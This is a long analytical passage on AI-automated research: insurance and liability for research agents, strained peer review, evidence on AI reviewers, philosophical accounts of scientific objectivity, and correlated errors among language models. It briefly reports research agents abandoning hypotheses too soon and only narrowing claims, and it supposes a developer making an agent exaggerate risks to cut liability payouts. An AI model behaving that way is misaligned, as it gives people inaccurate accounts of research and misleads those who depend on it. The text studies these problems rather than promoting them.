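The loading covers the insurer's costs and profit, and the risk that its estimate is wrong. In the example, each analysis causes $90 of expected harm to patients. If half of that harm leads to successful claims, the expected loss is $45. A 40% loading brings the premium to $63 per analysis, more than four times the $15 cost of a complete paper from one automated system.

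The insurer could offer a discount for better checking. If the $5 AI check catches 80% of errors, the expected loss falls to $9 and the premium to $12.60. Spending $5 would save the developer about $50 in premiums, so it would have a reason to run the check even without a court ruling that the precaution was reasonable. The $3,000 human check would cost more than it saved, even if it caught every error.

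Hartford Steam Boiler began insuring boilers in 1866 and sent engineers to inspect them. An insurer of research agents could similarly require complete logs, tests on data with known answers, and an independent rerun before any result reaches patients. It would also want the customer to pay part of each loss, because fully insured customers have less reason to be careful.

Insurers already sell some coverage for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London. It could pay, for instance, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85% and a loss resulted. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits.

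Insurers can write performance cover most easily when someone routinely learns whether the system was right. A shop, for example, finds out fairly quickly if its chatbot quoted the wrong price, but a laboratory that asks an agent for an analysis because it doesn't know the result has no correct answer to compare with the agent's. An insurer could test the agent on old studies with known results, but the agent might do better on those than on new ones, especially if they were in its training data.

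### Exclusions and correlated claims

Other insurers have been trying to avoid covering AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

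If the laboratory's policy has a broad AI exclusion, it might cover a statistician's error in a table but not the same error by an AI agent. In Germany, AssCompact's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) warns that the new liability law could leave gaps in businesses' existing cover, and urges brokers to check policies for such gaps before a claim arises.

Insurers are cautious partly because they lack data. Motor insurers can learn from millions of accidents, but research agents have hardly any history of claims. An insurer would need about 300,000 analyses without a claim to be 95% confident that the true claim rate was below 1 in 100,000. At 100,000 analyses a year, that would take three years, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

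Correlated claims are a more serious problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 laboratories, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim every year. It expects 10 claims a year. If the laboratories err independently, it will receive more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500, so a $20 million reserve will nearly always be enough.

Now suppose that all 1,000 laboratories use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that an update makes it misplace rows for everyone. The average is still 10 claims a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could handle a loss of $400 or $500 million at one company, but not a single AI provider's mistake that caused thousands of losses.

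An insurer can limit the total it will pay for faults in any one model, or spread its customers across several models. This would give laboratories a reason to use less popular systems, which might also make their errors easier for others to detect. But a limit leaves some victims of the worst failures without compensation.

Another option is for AI developers to share liability as American nuclear operators do. Each operator buys private insurance up to a fixed amount, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund. However, there are far fewer large AI developers than reactors, and one developer might account for most of the claims.

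The EU's Product Liability Directive requires the European Commission to report by December 2030 on the availability of product liability insurance. If insurers exclude AI from coverage before then, the directive may give patients a right to compensation from small developers that cannot pay it.

### Should the developer pay?

The developer is usually in the best position to prevent a fault in its agent. If the agent misplaces rows in a table, the developer could fix the fault once, while a thousand laboratories would each have to check their own tables. The developer also has test results that its customers cannot see, and more money than a typical research group. Strict liability would give it a reason to look for faults even when a patient could never prove that it should have found them.

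The benefit could extend beyond the cases that reach court. In the example, the agent produces 1,000 faulty papers a year and only one leads to a harmful trial. The developer can't tell in advance which one, so it has to reduce errors across all 1,000 to avoid that claim.

The main objection is that liability would discourage useful research. A developer worried about lawsuits might refuse to analyse medical data, or charge prices that only drug companies could afford. Something similar happened in the 1980s, when several American vaccine makers left the market after a wave of lawsuits. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a no-fault fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that pays people injured by vaccines.

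A similar fund for research AI would spare patients from proving what went wrong inside an agent. The revised EU directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people who cannot recover damages from anyone else. Each developer's contribution should depend on its record of errors, because with a flat charge a careless developer would pay no more than a careful one.

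Liability could also make people less willing to report their own mistakes. A laboratory that finds the misplaced rows might consult its lawyers before telling the company, while patients keep taking 40 mg. American courts already do not accept repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence. Lawmakers could give prompt corrections the same protection, and insurers could make early reporting a condition of cover.

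Even well-designed liability would not cover most false results. An error in a paper about distant galaxies may waste years of other researchers' time, but it injures nobody, so the developer of an agent sold only to astronomers would face hardly any claims. Liability would also penalize understating a risk more than exaggerating it. If the agent had placed the results one row too high, 20 mg would have looked as dangerous as 40 mg is, and the company might have dropped a useful drug. The patients who needed it would never have known, and would have had nobody to sue. A developer that pays only for injuries could therefore reduce its payouts by making its agent exaggerate every risk.

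## Whether checking can keep pace with output

Most false results never lead to a lawsuit, so science depends on checking to find them. A field's checking capacity is the amount of competent verification it can do in a given time. Before publication, most of that work falls to peer reviewers, who are usually unpaid and have no more time to review when more papers arrive.

### More papers for the same reviewers

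*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites publishers' own figures showing that submissions to Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025, from 3.5 million to more than 4.2 million, and submissions to Springer Nature rose by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. For much of the twentieth century, the number of published papers grew by only 4–6% a year.

Reviewers now turn down most requests. In data from one major submission system, they accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. Journals more than doubled the number of invitations over that period, so reviewers probably did about as much work as before. If journals had sent exactly twice as many, 43 acceptances for every 100 invitations would have become 44 for every 200. Meanwhile, the number of papers grew, and editors spent longer looking for someone to read each one.

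AI conferences have grown even faster. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* that two of the largest, ICLR and ICML, together received 23,779 submissions in 2025 and 44,180 in 2026. They also cite an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 in full, against the conference's rules, so the number of completed reviews overstates how much checking people did.

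### What one journal's editors saw

In *More Versus Better*, a study of the management journal Organization Science's own records, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran AI-detection software on the abstracts of 6,957 submissions from January 2021 to February 2026. The journal received 42% more submissions in the 23 months from January 2024 than in the 23 months from January 2022, and papers with AI-generated writing accounted for nearly all of the increase. The comparison may understate the growth since ChatGPT's release because the earlier period includes its first year.

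| AI score of the abstract | Submissions since ChatGPT | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The editors did not have these scores when they made their decisions, and probably did not recognise most of the AI writing. They seem to have rejected the papers for being weak, but AI may not have been the cause. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI use and rejection disappeared, which suggests that researchers who write weaker papers rely on AI more.

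AI has also changed the reviews. According to WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals*, more than 30% of the journal's reviews involve some AI, and these are harder to read and focus more on theory and less on data. The Brighter Side's *AI is flooding peer review* reports that human reviews correlated with the editors' decisions, while reviews written largely by AI did not. The editors had to do more of the judging themselves, so the journal appointed more deputy editors. It can still screen submissions, but only because a few experienced people now spend more time on papers they will reject.

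### How cheaper research could reduce verified knowledge

Achim's paper presents an equilibrium model of peer review, in which each participant responds as well as possible to what the others do. The number of researchers is fixed, so the problem it describes would exist even without a flood of papers. There are three groups of participants:

1. Researchers know how good their own work is. Each chooses a paper's scope, meaning roughly how broad and ambitious it is, and a wider scope costs more to produce.
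2. An editor can see a paper's scope but not its quality. She announces how deeply reviewers will examine papers of each scope, and tries to maximise verified knowledge, the scientific contribution that review can be expected to establish.
3. Reviewers volunteer more time when they expect an average hour of reviewing to establish more knowledge.

Scope helps the editor direct reviewers towards the best work, because stronger researchers have more to gain from an ambitious paper. A weaker researcher will settle for a modest paper as long as

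extra value of the ambitious paper and its review ≤ extra cost of producing it

Suppose an ambitious paper is worth 6 units more to a researcher than a modest one but takes 8 units more effort. She writes the modest one. If AI reduces the extra effort to 2 units, she writes the ambitious one, and the editor can no longer infer anything from its scope.

The editor can respond by requiring an even wider scope, until imitation again costs the weaker researcher 6 units. But reviewers then have more material to examine in every strong paper. Or she can make the two kinds of review more alike, giving strong papers less scrutiny than they deserve and weak papers more. Either way, an hour of reviewing establishes less knowledge, so reviewers volunteer fewer hours. They stop at the point where

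marginal cost of reviewing time = φ × V ÷ T

Here V is verified knowledge, T is the total time reviewers supply, and φ is how much they care about contributing to science. If the marginal cost rises in proportion to T, then T² is proportional to V, so a 19% fall in verified knowledge comes with a 10% fall in reviewing time.

Achim proves that once production is cheap enough, further cost reductions can never increase either quantity and can reduce both, even if the editor always chooses the best possible policy. If she could observe quality directly, cheaper production would never reduce either. The decline may also stop once she treats every paper alike, because she is then no longer making distinctions that cheaper production could erode.

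The result depends on several assumptions. The most doubtful is that AI makes papers easier to produce but not easier to review. Achim shows that better checking tools, or a reliable early sign of quality, would increase both verified knowledge and the time spent reviewing, but the model can't predict whether those improvements will outpace the growing ease of production. The model also assumes that researchers want their work to make a verified contribution, whereas many universities reward them for the number of papers they publish. Nobody has estimated how easy production must become before the decline begins.

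Organization Science's editors could still recognise many weak papers without relying on the papers' scope, so the journal is closer to the case in which quality is visible. But other signs of quality are becoming less reliable. Achim cites a study by Kusumegi and others in which more sophisticated writing predicted publication for papers written by people but failure for papers written with AI.

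### When errors accumulate

A simple calculation shows what checking has to achieve. The numbers are only illustrative. If N is the number of new errors published each year, C is the number of checks, and D is the average number of errors that each check finds and gets corrected, then

uncorrected errors next year = uncorrected errors now + N − C × D

Uncorrected errors accumulate when the number of new errors each year exceeds the number of checks multiplied by the share of checks that lead to a correction. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, of which 100 contain a serious error. Its members carry out 400 checks a year, mostly on papers they already doubt, and one check in four leads to a correction. They therefore correct 100 errors a year, and a backlog of 500 uncorrected errors stays the same size.

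If AI doubles the number of papers and the error rate stays the same, the field publishes 200 errors a year and still corrects 100. The backlog reaches 1,000 in five years. If AI also halves the error rate, the backlog doesn't grow, so more papers need not mean more uncorrected errors.

AI could also double the number of checks to 800, but this would help only if the new checks found errors that the old ones missed. If they found the same 100 errors again, D would fall from 0.25 to 0.125 and the backlog would grow as fast as before. D also falls when journals ignore valid reports. The value of AI reviewers therefore depends on how often they are right and how often they find errors that other checks missed.

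### 2,960 criticisms

AAAI, another large AI conference, had an AI system review all 22,977 submissions to the main track of its 2026 meeting. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on what AI reviews contain in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They collected the original reviews of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals and had three AI models review the same early manuscripts. The models could read the supplementary files and code and search the web, but not the publishers' sites. Forty-five scientists from matching fields spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms, without relying on whether a reviewer had recommended acceptance.

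A scientist decided whether each criticism was correct. She rated the importance of the correct ones and, for those that mattered at all, judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. She also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, important and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
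| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

All three models made more false criticisms than the best human, but their correct criticisms tended to be more important. Only GPT-5.2 beat the best human by a statistically significant margin in the last column. Kim and colleagues limited the models to five criticisms per paper. This may have helped the models, although the researchers regard it as a stricter test for AI. Human reviewers made almost nine criticisms each, and every remark about a typo lowered their score. Importance was also partly subjective, since two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on its importance only 60% of the time.

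The overlap between reviewers' criticisms matters more for checking capacity. Kim and colleagues counted two criticisms as similar if they made the same complaint about the same part of a paper. An AI judge, which agreed with human labels 93% of the time on a test set, compared more than 65,000 pairs. Criticisms by two different models were similar in 21% of pairs, compared with 3% for two people. Three AI reviews therefore provide much less than three times the checking of one, and the models may all miss the same error.

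A single AI reviewer raised 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about as many as a second human did (26%), so a journal could replace one of its three reviewers with a model and lose little variety. If it replaced all three, the models would raise only 46% of the human criticisms. About a quarter of the models' criticisms were new, roughly one per review, and experts judged about half of the new ones correct, important and well supported.

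This adds capacity, but somebody has to pick out the useful criticisms. The models often made mistakes about a subfield's methods, lost track of long supplementary files or exaggerated minor faults. Developers have since released better models, but the study is weak evidence on whether AI can screen out bad papers, because all 82 were already good enough for a selective journal to publish. Changes to a manuscript that do nothing to improve its evidence can also mislead automated reviewers, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*.

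### Errors that authors catch themselves

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) gives its criticisms to authors before they submit, so referees don't have to sort through them. Jayaram and colleagues designed it to solve the problem that running a model repeatedly leaves a person many alleged faults to read for each critical one. If each run lists 10 alleged faults and has a 10% chance of finding a critical one, ten runs will find one critical fault on average, but a person has to read about 100 allegations to locate it.

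PAT divides a paper into sections and assigns more computing to the difficult ones. Separate agents examine each section with the whole paper available for context. Another agent then removes duplicates, searches the web to check whether doubtful theorems or papers exist, and writes a single report.

Google tested PAT on 26 papers in mathematics and computer science that contained 29 known errors in equations or proofs. The papers came from Guijin Son's collection of flawed papers, on which the best model found 21% of the errors in 2025. A single run of Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the 29 errors, and PAT found 26. The new test used only part of the collection and more lenient grading, so the improvement since 2025 is smaller than it looks. Jayaram and colleagues also don't report how many false alarms PAT raised. They claim that authors who had used PAT would have caught nearly all of the errors,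 but this assumes that those authors would have believed the right warnings.

The tool has also had two large trials, at the theoretical computer science conference STOC and at ICML. It reviewed more than 4,700 papers before submission, and only the authors saw the reports. In a survey answered by 124 STOC authors and 733 ICML authors, more than 90% of respondents at each conference said they would use the tool again. 12% at STOC and 35% at ICML said it had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% at ICML said they ran new experiments because of it. But only 56% at STOC and 65% at ICML said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

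Authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to answer, and Google was evaluating its own product. Still, the approach saves scarce time, because an author can often dismiss in minutes a false alarm that would take a referee hours. The author also has a strong reason to fix a real error before anyone else sees it. The approach works less well for automated science, where the operator of a pipeline may understand the paper no better than the referee does. People can also trust AI too much, as the AI-assisted teams in Brodeur and colleagues' trial may have done when they missed major coding errors.

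### What human judgement supplied

A pipeline could use AI reviews to correct its own papers before a person reads them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data differs from what a model was built to handle.

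For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors. It did all the engineering. It searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's two papers as they would conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

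The agents had started with hypotheses much like those of the original authors, but gave up on them after small tests with handpicked or artificial data. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would, which a reviewer called "a huge leap".

The AI reviewers had noticed many of the same faults. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But it listed fatal objections alongside minor ones, and the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers. The reviews may not have been very discerning, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

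People had supplied the questions and the budgets, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable draft. The original authors contributed a sense of which objections mattered most and how much evidence would settle the question. The agents lacked this sense, which the authors had developed by working on the same problem for months.

The study covers only two papers. The graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

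Each agent used between $1,000 and $1,250 of its model budget, while Kirgis and colleagues say that reviews this thorough take experts days. At $60 an hour, two working days would cost $960. Establishing that an automated paper is worthless can therefore cost about as much as having the model write it, and it is much harder to buy more expert time than more model use.

### Deciding what to check

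People mostly check papers they already doubt. They find many errors per check this way, but they miss errors in papers that look as sound as the hip study did.

Random audits would reach those papers too, and even a modest number would give a fair idea of how common errors are. If 40 of 400 randomly chosen papers were wrong, the true rate would probably be between 7% and 13%. Audits would also put the most pressure on people who publish the most. With a 1% audit rate, someone who writes one paper a year could expect an audit about once a century, while the operator of a pipeline that produces 100 papers a year would have a 63% chance each year of at least one audit. Audits would deter carelessness only if failing one had consequences for the operator's other papers.

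Most random audits check papers that few people will use. Suppose 200 of 2,000 papers are seriously wrong, and the field can check 400 of them, with each check having an 80% chance of catching a serious error. One hundred of the papers will each support 50 later studies, and the other 1,900 will each support one. Random audits would find about 32 errors and protect about 110 later studies from them. If the field checked the 100 influential papers first and chose the other 300 at random, it would still find about 32 errors but protect about 424 later studies.

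Nobody knows at publication which papers will become influential. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, propose a way to handle this problem within research projects. An unchecked idea does little harm while people treat it as provisional, but becomes a liability when another claim or decision depends on it. They would set "decision gates" at those points. Before the project continues, researchers must check the claims the next step relies on, or a named person must accept the risk of leaving them unchecked.

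The same rule would suit published work. The hospital manager, for example, would have to get the hip study's code checked before hiring weekend physiotherapists. The rule works less well when a claim gains influence gradually. If fifty later studies each rely on it a little, their authors may all decide it isn't worth checking. Journals could automatically trigger a check at, say, the tenth citation, but they would have to ignore citations that pipelines had added to get a rival's paper audited.

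Submission limits reduce the number of papers without selecting among them. An author who can submit only three papers a year has to decide which ones are worth sending, however many AI helps to produce. But a limit is unfair to productive groups, and people can evade it by submitting under other people's names. Times Higher Education reported that submissions to arXiv kept rising despite its author cap.

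A limit also does little about the imitation in Achim's model, since a weak researcher can still use one of her slots for a paper that only looks ambitious. Achim finds the same fault in flat submission fees, which discourage people from submitting but don't help sort those who still do. A fee that rises with a paper's scope could help sort them. In the earlier example, the ambitious paper was worth 6 units more to the weaker researcher and cost her only 2 more once she had AI, so an extra fee of more than 4 would stop her from imitating. If the ambitious paper is worth 10 units more to a stronger researcher and also costs her 2 more, she would still write it if the extra fee was below 8. However, a rich laboratory could pay such a fee for weak work more easily than a poor one could pay it for strong work.

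The remaining option is to make each check take less work by requiring authors to provide working code, a formal statement of each theorem, or a map of their claims like Ma's blueprints. Celik and Al-Hashimi's version of the map also records who proposed each claim, who has checked it and when, so that when a mistake is corrected, reviewers can find everything that relied on it. AI agents could draw up most of the map, but a person would have to confirm it.

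Journals could reasonably require every automated paper to be in checkable form. Software could then run the routine checks on all of them, and people could spend most of their time on claims that others are about to use and a small share on random audits. But a checkable paper isn't necessarily a good one. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents supplied code to reproduce every result, and it still took an expert to see that the results did not answer the question.

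## Objectivity as a property of scientific communities

Some philosophers and sociologists think science is objective because scientists correct each other, catching errors that others missed, and not because individual scientists are especially fair or careful. If they are right, a biased AI system could contribute to objective science as long as others criticised its work, but even an excellent system could not be objective on its own.

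### Crusoe's laboratory

Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that objectivity is a property of scientific communities. He imagined that Robinson Crusoe had built laboratories on his island and written papers whose results matched those of real scientists. Popper denied that this was fully science, because nobody else was there to check Crusoe's results or correct his prejudices.

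idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity* (2016) transcribes a passage in which Popper credits objectivity to "the friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists". In his account, rivals treat a confident claim as a challenge, and they settle disputes by observations and experiments that anyone who takes the trouble can repeat. A thousand AI agents running on one model might be in much the same position as Popper's Robinson Crusoe, who does science alone with nobody else to check his results, if their mistakes are similar enough.

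In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that scientists hold each other to. They judge claims by impersonal criteria, whoever makes them. They treat findings as common property and put the advance of knowledge ahead of private gain. The fourth norm, organised scepticism, requires them to suspend judgement until they have examined the evidence and logic.

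Merton thought fraud was very rare in science. He attributed this to "rigorous policing" by fellow experts and saw no good evidence that scientists were unusually honest. He now seems to have underestimated fraud, but his explanation still makes sense, and it implies that false claims will become more common wherever experts stop checking for them. It also assumes that scientists have something to lose, which AI agents don't have.

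### Longino's four conditions

Helen Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, explains why it isn't enough for individual researchers to be careful. Data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions. For example, a correlation between a hormone and a behaviour is evidence of causation only if we assume that the hormone isn't a by-product of whatever causes the behaviour. Researchers often don't notice such assumptions, and social values can enter science through them. Critics who don't share an assumption are more likely to notice it, as the team that asked about the rehabilitation ward did.

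Longino proposes four conditions that a community must meet for criticism to work:

1. There are recognised venues for criticism.
2. The community takes up criticism, which means that it responds and sometimes changes its mind.
3. It has public standards that critics can appeal to, including its aims, methods, assumptions and ethical rules. Critics can challenge the standards too.
4. It has tempered equality of intellectual authority. Arguments count on their merits and not because of the arguer's power, although the community can allow for differences in knowledge.

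### Critics who waste everyone's time

One objection is that these conditions seem to oblige scientists to answer everybody. Tobacco companies paid for studies that questioned whether smoking causes lung cancer, and the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued in 2015 that such dissent can hold science back.

Longino answers this mainly with the third condition, public standards. These "delimit what will count as legitimate criticism", so a critic has to appeal to something the community recognises, such as a fault in the data. The community can also give less weight to people who don't know the subject, because the fourth condition includes the word "tempered".

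Holding critics to shared standards works fairly well against incompetent critics, but less well against well-funded critics acting in bad faith, who can pay for studies that meet the standards on paper. Tightening the standards to keep them out may also exclude honest outsiders. Longino's safeguard is that the standards are themselves open to criticism, but bad-faith critics can exploit that too.

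Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that Longino's objectivity amounts to agreement about local standards, and that her reason for wanting diverse scientists is political. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes a more familiar idea of objectivity, which concerns what stays constant from one perspective to another. A room has a single temperature even though it may feel hot to one person and cold to another, and a community could agree on the wrong temperature.

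Longino concedes part of this. She calls a claim narrowly justified if it has survived criticism from every perspective within a community, and broadly justified if it has also survived criticism from outside. Assumptions that everyone in the community shares escape criticism, and may gain strength because they seem to have survived it. She proposes seeking out other communities, though the ones with useful criticisms may be far away or not yet exist. Readers who agree with Freedman about the word "objectivity" can still use the four conditions to help find errors.

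### The conditions in a system of AI agents

Suppose one developer runs a research system in which some agents propose hypotheses, others test them and others review the results.

Software can easily provide a venue for criticism, with a page for every claim where any agent can post an objection. Zong and Zhang's proposed record of checks is a venue of this kind. But if only the developer's agents can read and post, the system is still as isolated as Crusoe on his island, so people outside it need access too. Researchers could test whether they have it by submitting valid criticisms from outside and counting how many appear beside the claims they concern.

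Uptake of criticism is harder. An agent can revise a paper within minutes of being criticized, but it may revise too little, like the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study that added caveats when they should have started again. It may also accept invalid criticism. Testers could send it 100 valid objections and 100 plausible but invalid ones. If it changes its conclusion after 90 of the valid objections and 80 of the invalid ones, it is mostly obeying its critics. Testers should also look for the same mistake in the agent's next hundred papers, because correcting one paper doesn't normally change the underlying model. The developer has to retrain the model or give it a lasting memory of its corrections. At a journal, an editor still has to decide on the correction.

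An agent can apply a written standard more consistently than a tired referee. However, its verdicts may depend less on that standard than on preferences it acquired in training, which aren't public and which nobody can appeal to. To check, a tester can change one written rule, such as by counting every ward as hospital, and see whether the verdicts change accordingly. People still have to choose the standards. Longino argues that truth alone is too broad an aim to direct research, so communities look for the kinds of truth that serve their purposes. The hospital manager wants to know when beds become free, while a patient may care more about when he can climb his own stairs.

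One way to test equality of authority is to send the same objection under the names of a professor, a student and an AI agent, and compare the responses. Merton's first norm, universalism, requires the responses to be the same. But agents built on the same model shouldn't each count as a separate critic. Ownership is a bigger threat to equality than prejudice, since the developer can switch off an AI reviewer whose objections are inconvenient. People who don't work for the developer should therefore control some of the reviewers.

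Zong and Zhang think people would have to stay involved even if AI became much better at checking, because people and institutions have to answer for what enters the shared record. They need to be able to understand and contest the evidence.

### Three checks with a shared blind spot

Several checks are much less useful when they share a common-cause error, a mistake that comes from the same model, data or assumption. Suppose each of three checks misses 20% of the serious errors in a field's papers. If they fail independently, the share that all three miss is

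0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Now suppose that 30% of each check's misses have a cause common to all three. Then all three miss the same 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of errors. Each check misses another 14% for reasons of its own. These come from the remaining 94% of errors, so each check's miss rate there is 0.14 ÷ 0.94, or about 15%:

missed by all three = 0.06 + 0.94 × (0.14 ÷ 0.94)³ ≈ 0.063, or 6.3%

If three checks each miss 20% of errors and share a blind spot, 63 out of 1,000 errors get through, instead of the 8 that would if the checks were unrelated. A fourth check with the same blind spot would only reduce the 63 to 60, while an unrelated one that also misses 20% would reduce it to about 13. Even replacing one of the three checks with an unrelated one that misses half of all errors would reduce the 63 to 40. A mediocre reviewer who makes different mistakes can therefore be more useful than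 another good one who makes the same mistakes.

Simulations in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) support the same conclusion. As AI-assisted research grows, the extra output offsets random noise, with diminishing returns, but errors become correlated and blind spots become shared.

### How often language models fail together

The 30% is an assumption. Nobody seems to have measured how often several AI reviewers miss the same serious error in a paper for the same reason. Kim and colleagues did find that AI reviewers of Nature papers repeat each other's criticisms far more than human reviewers do. Researchers have much more often measured whether models give the same wrong answers to questions.

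*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that such agreement depends on how attractive the wrong answers are.

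Voting does little to correct mistakes that most models share. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Combining copies of one model helps even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough numerical estimates. For the typical model, a team of 30 copies achieved about 2% of the reduction in error that unbiased, independent estimates would have given.

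Most of these studies compare models two at a time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that such comparisons can't establish how often a whole group fails at once. A small example shows why. Two groups of three models, A, B and C, each answer four questions:

| Question | Wrong in the first group | Wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | A, B and C |
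| 2 | B and C | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | A and B | C |

In both groups, every model gets two questions wrong, and every pair of models gets one of the same questions wrong. The first group always includes a model with the right answer, but every model in the second group gets question 1 wrong, so no vote or other way of choosing among their answers can produce the right one.

Chen gave 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 330 problems from a mathematics benchmark. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% he predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. That is only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

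Some models make different errors from others. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.90 between the errors of eight models across 62 tasks, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. But the errors of the two best performers, a Claude model and a Gemini model, had a correlation of only 0.12. A journal could look for pairs with weakly correlated errors, though it would have to test them on the kind of papers it publishes.

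### Whether AI narrows research

Models that make the same mistakes may also propose the same research. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) collected 219,655 research ideas from agents given sets of five related papers. The ideas were 7.5% less spread out in meaning than human papers in the same research areas, even though the agents were told to produce novel ideas. They also stayed closer to the starting papers than later human work did. Combining ideas from different models or agent systems didn't close the gap, and mathematics was the only one of 12 fields without a gap.

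Four of the five models were fairly small, so the study may be a poor guide to the best current systems. But the fifth, GPT-5.4, produced the least spread-out ideas of the five.

Published science also shows some evidence of narrowing. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Papers that used AI covered 4.63% less topical ground than others and were associated with 22% less engagement between scientists in later work. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, so using AI may help individual scientists while narrowing the field. Most of this AI was older machine learning, which researchers tend to use where data are plentiful, so the narrowing may be due more to the supply of data than to anything a language model would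 do.

More recent evidence points the other way. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, studied 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The range of topics in physics and mathematics hardly changed after language models became popular in late 2022. It shrank in computer science, but that trend had begun years earlier. In biomedicine it seemed to fall sharply after 2022, but much of the apparent decline disappeared when the researchers removed standard phrases about licences, disclosures and authors' roles. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) even found that scientists explored more fields as language models spread, though it doesn't claim that the models caused this.

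These findings are compatible because people who use a language model to write or search still mostly choose their own questions, while Tang and Yang's agents chose the questions themselves. Narrowing is therefore a reasonable worry about automated science, but not yet an established fact about science as a whole.

### People have blind spots too

Human scientists also share training, incentives and bad habits. Thousands of biologists let spreadsheet software convert gene names into dates, and most brain-imaging researchers accepted their software's assumptions about noise. A fair test would compare AI checkers with human scientists who make these shared errors.

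People still seem to err more independently than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. But independence helps only if the checkers are also somewhat accurate. If three people each miss 60% of errors independently, all three will miss 22% of them, compared with 6.3% for the three related checks. Adding one of these people to the three related checks would lower their joint miss rate to 3.8%, so AI and people can do better together than either group alone.

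Developers could also deliberately make automated critics diverse, which is hard to do with people. They could train critics on different data, give them different tools, or reward them for valid objections that the others missed. Different instructions alone probably won't be enough. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested programs by twelve models on 224 problems and found that changing the prompting strategy made almost no difference. Combining different models helped most, but voting still gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have given. Separate development doesn't guarantee independence either, since two separately written proof checkers accepted the same false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

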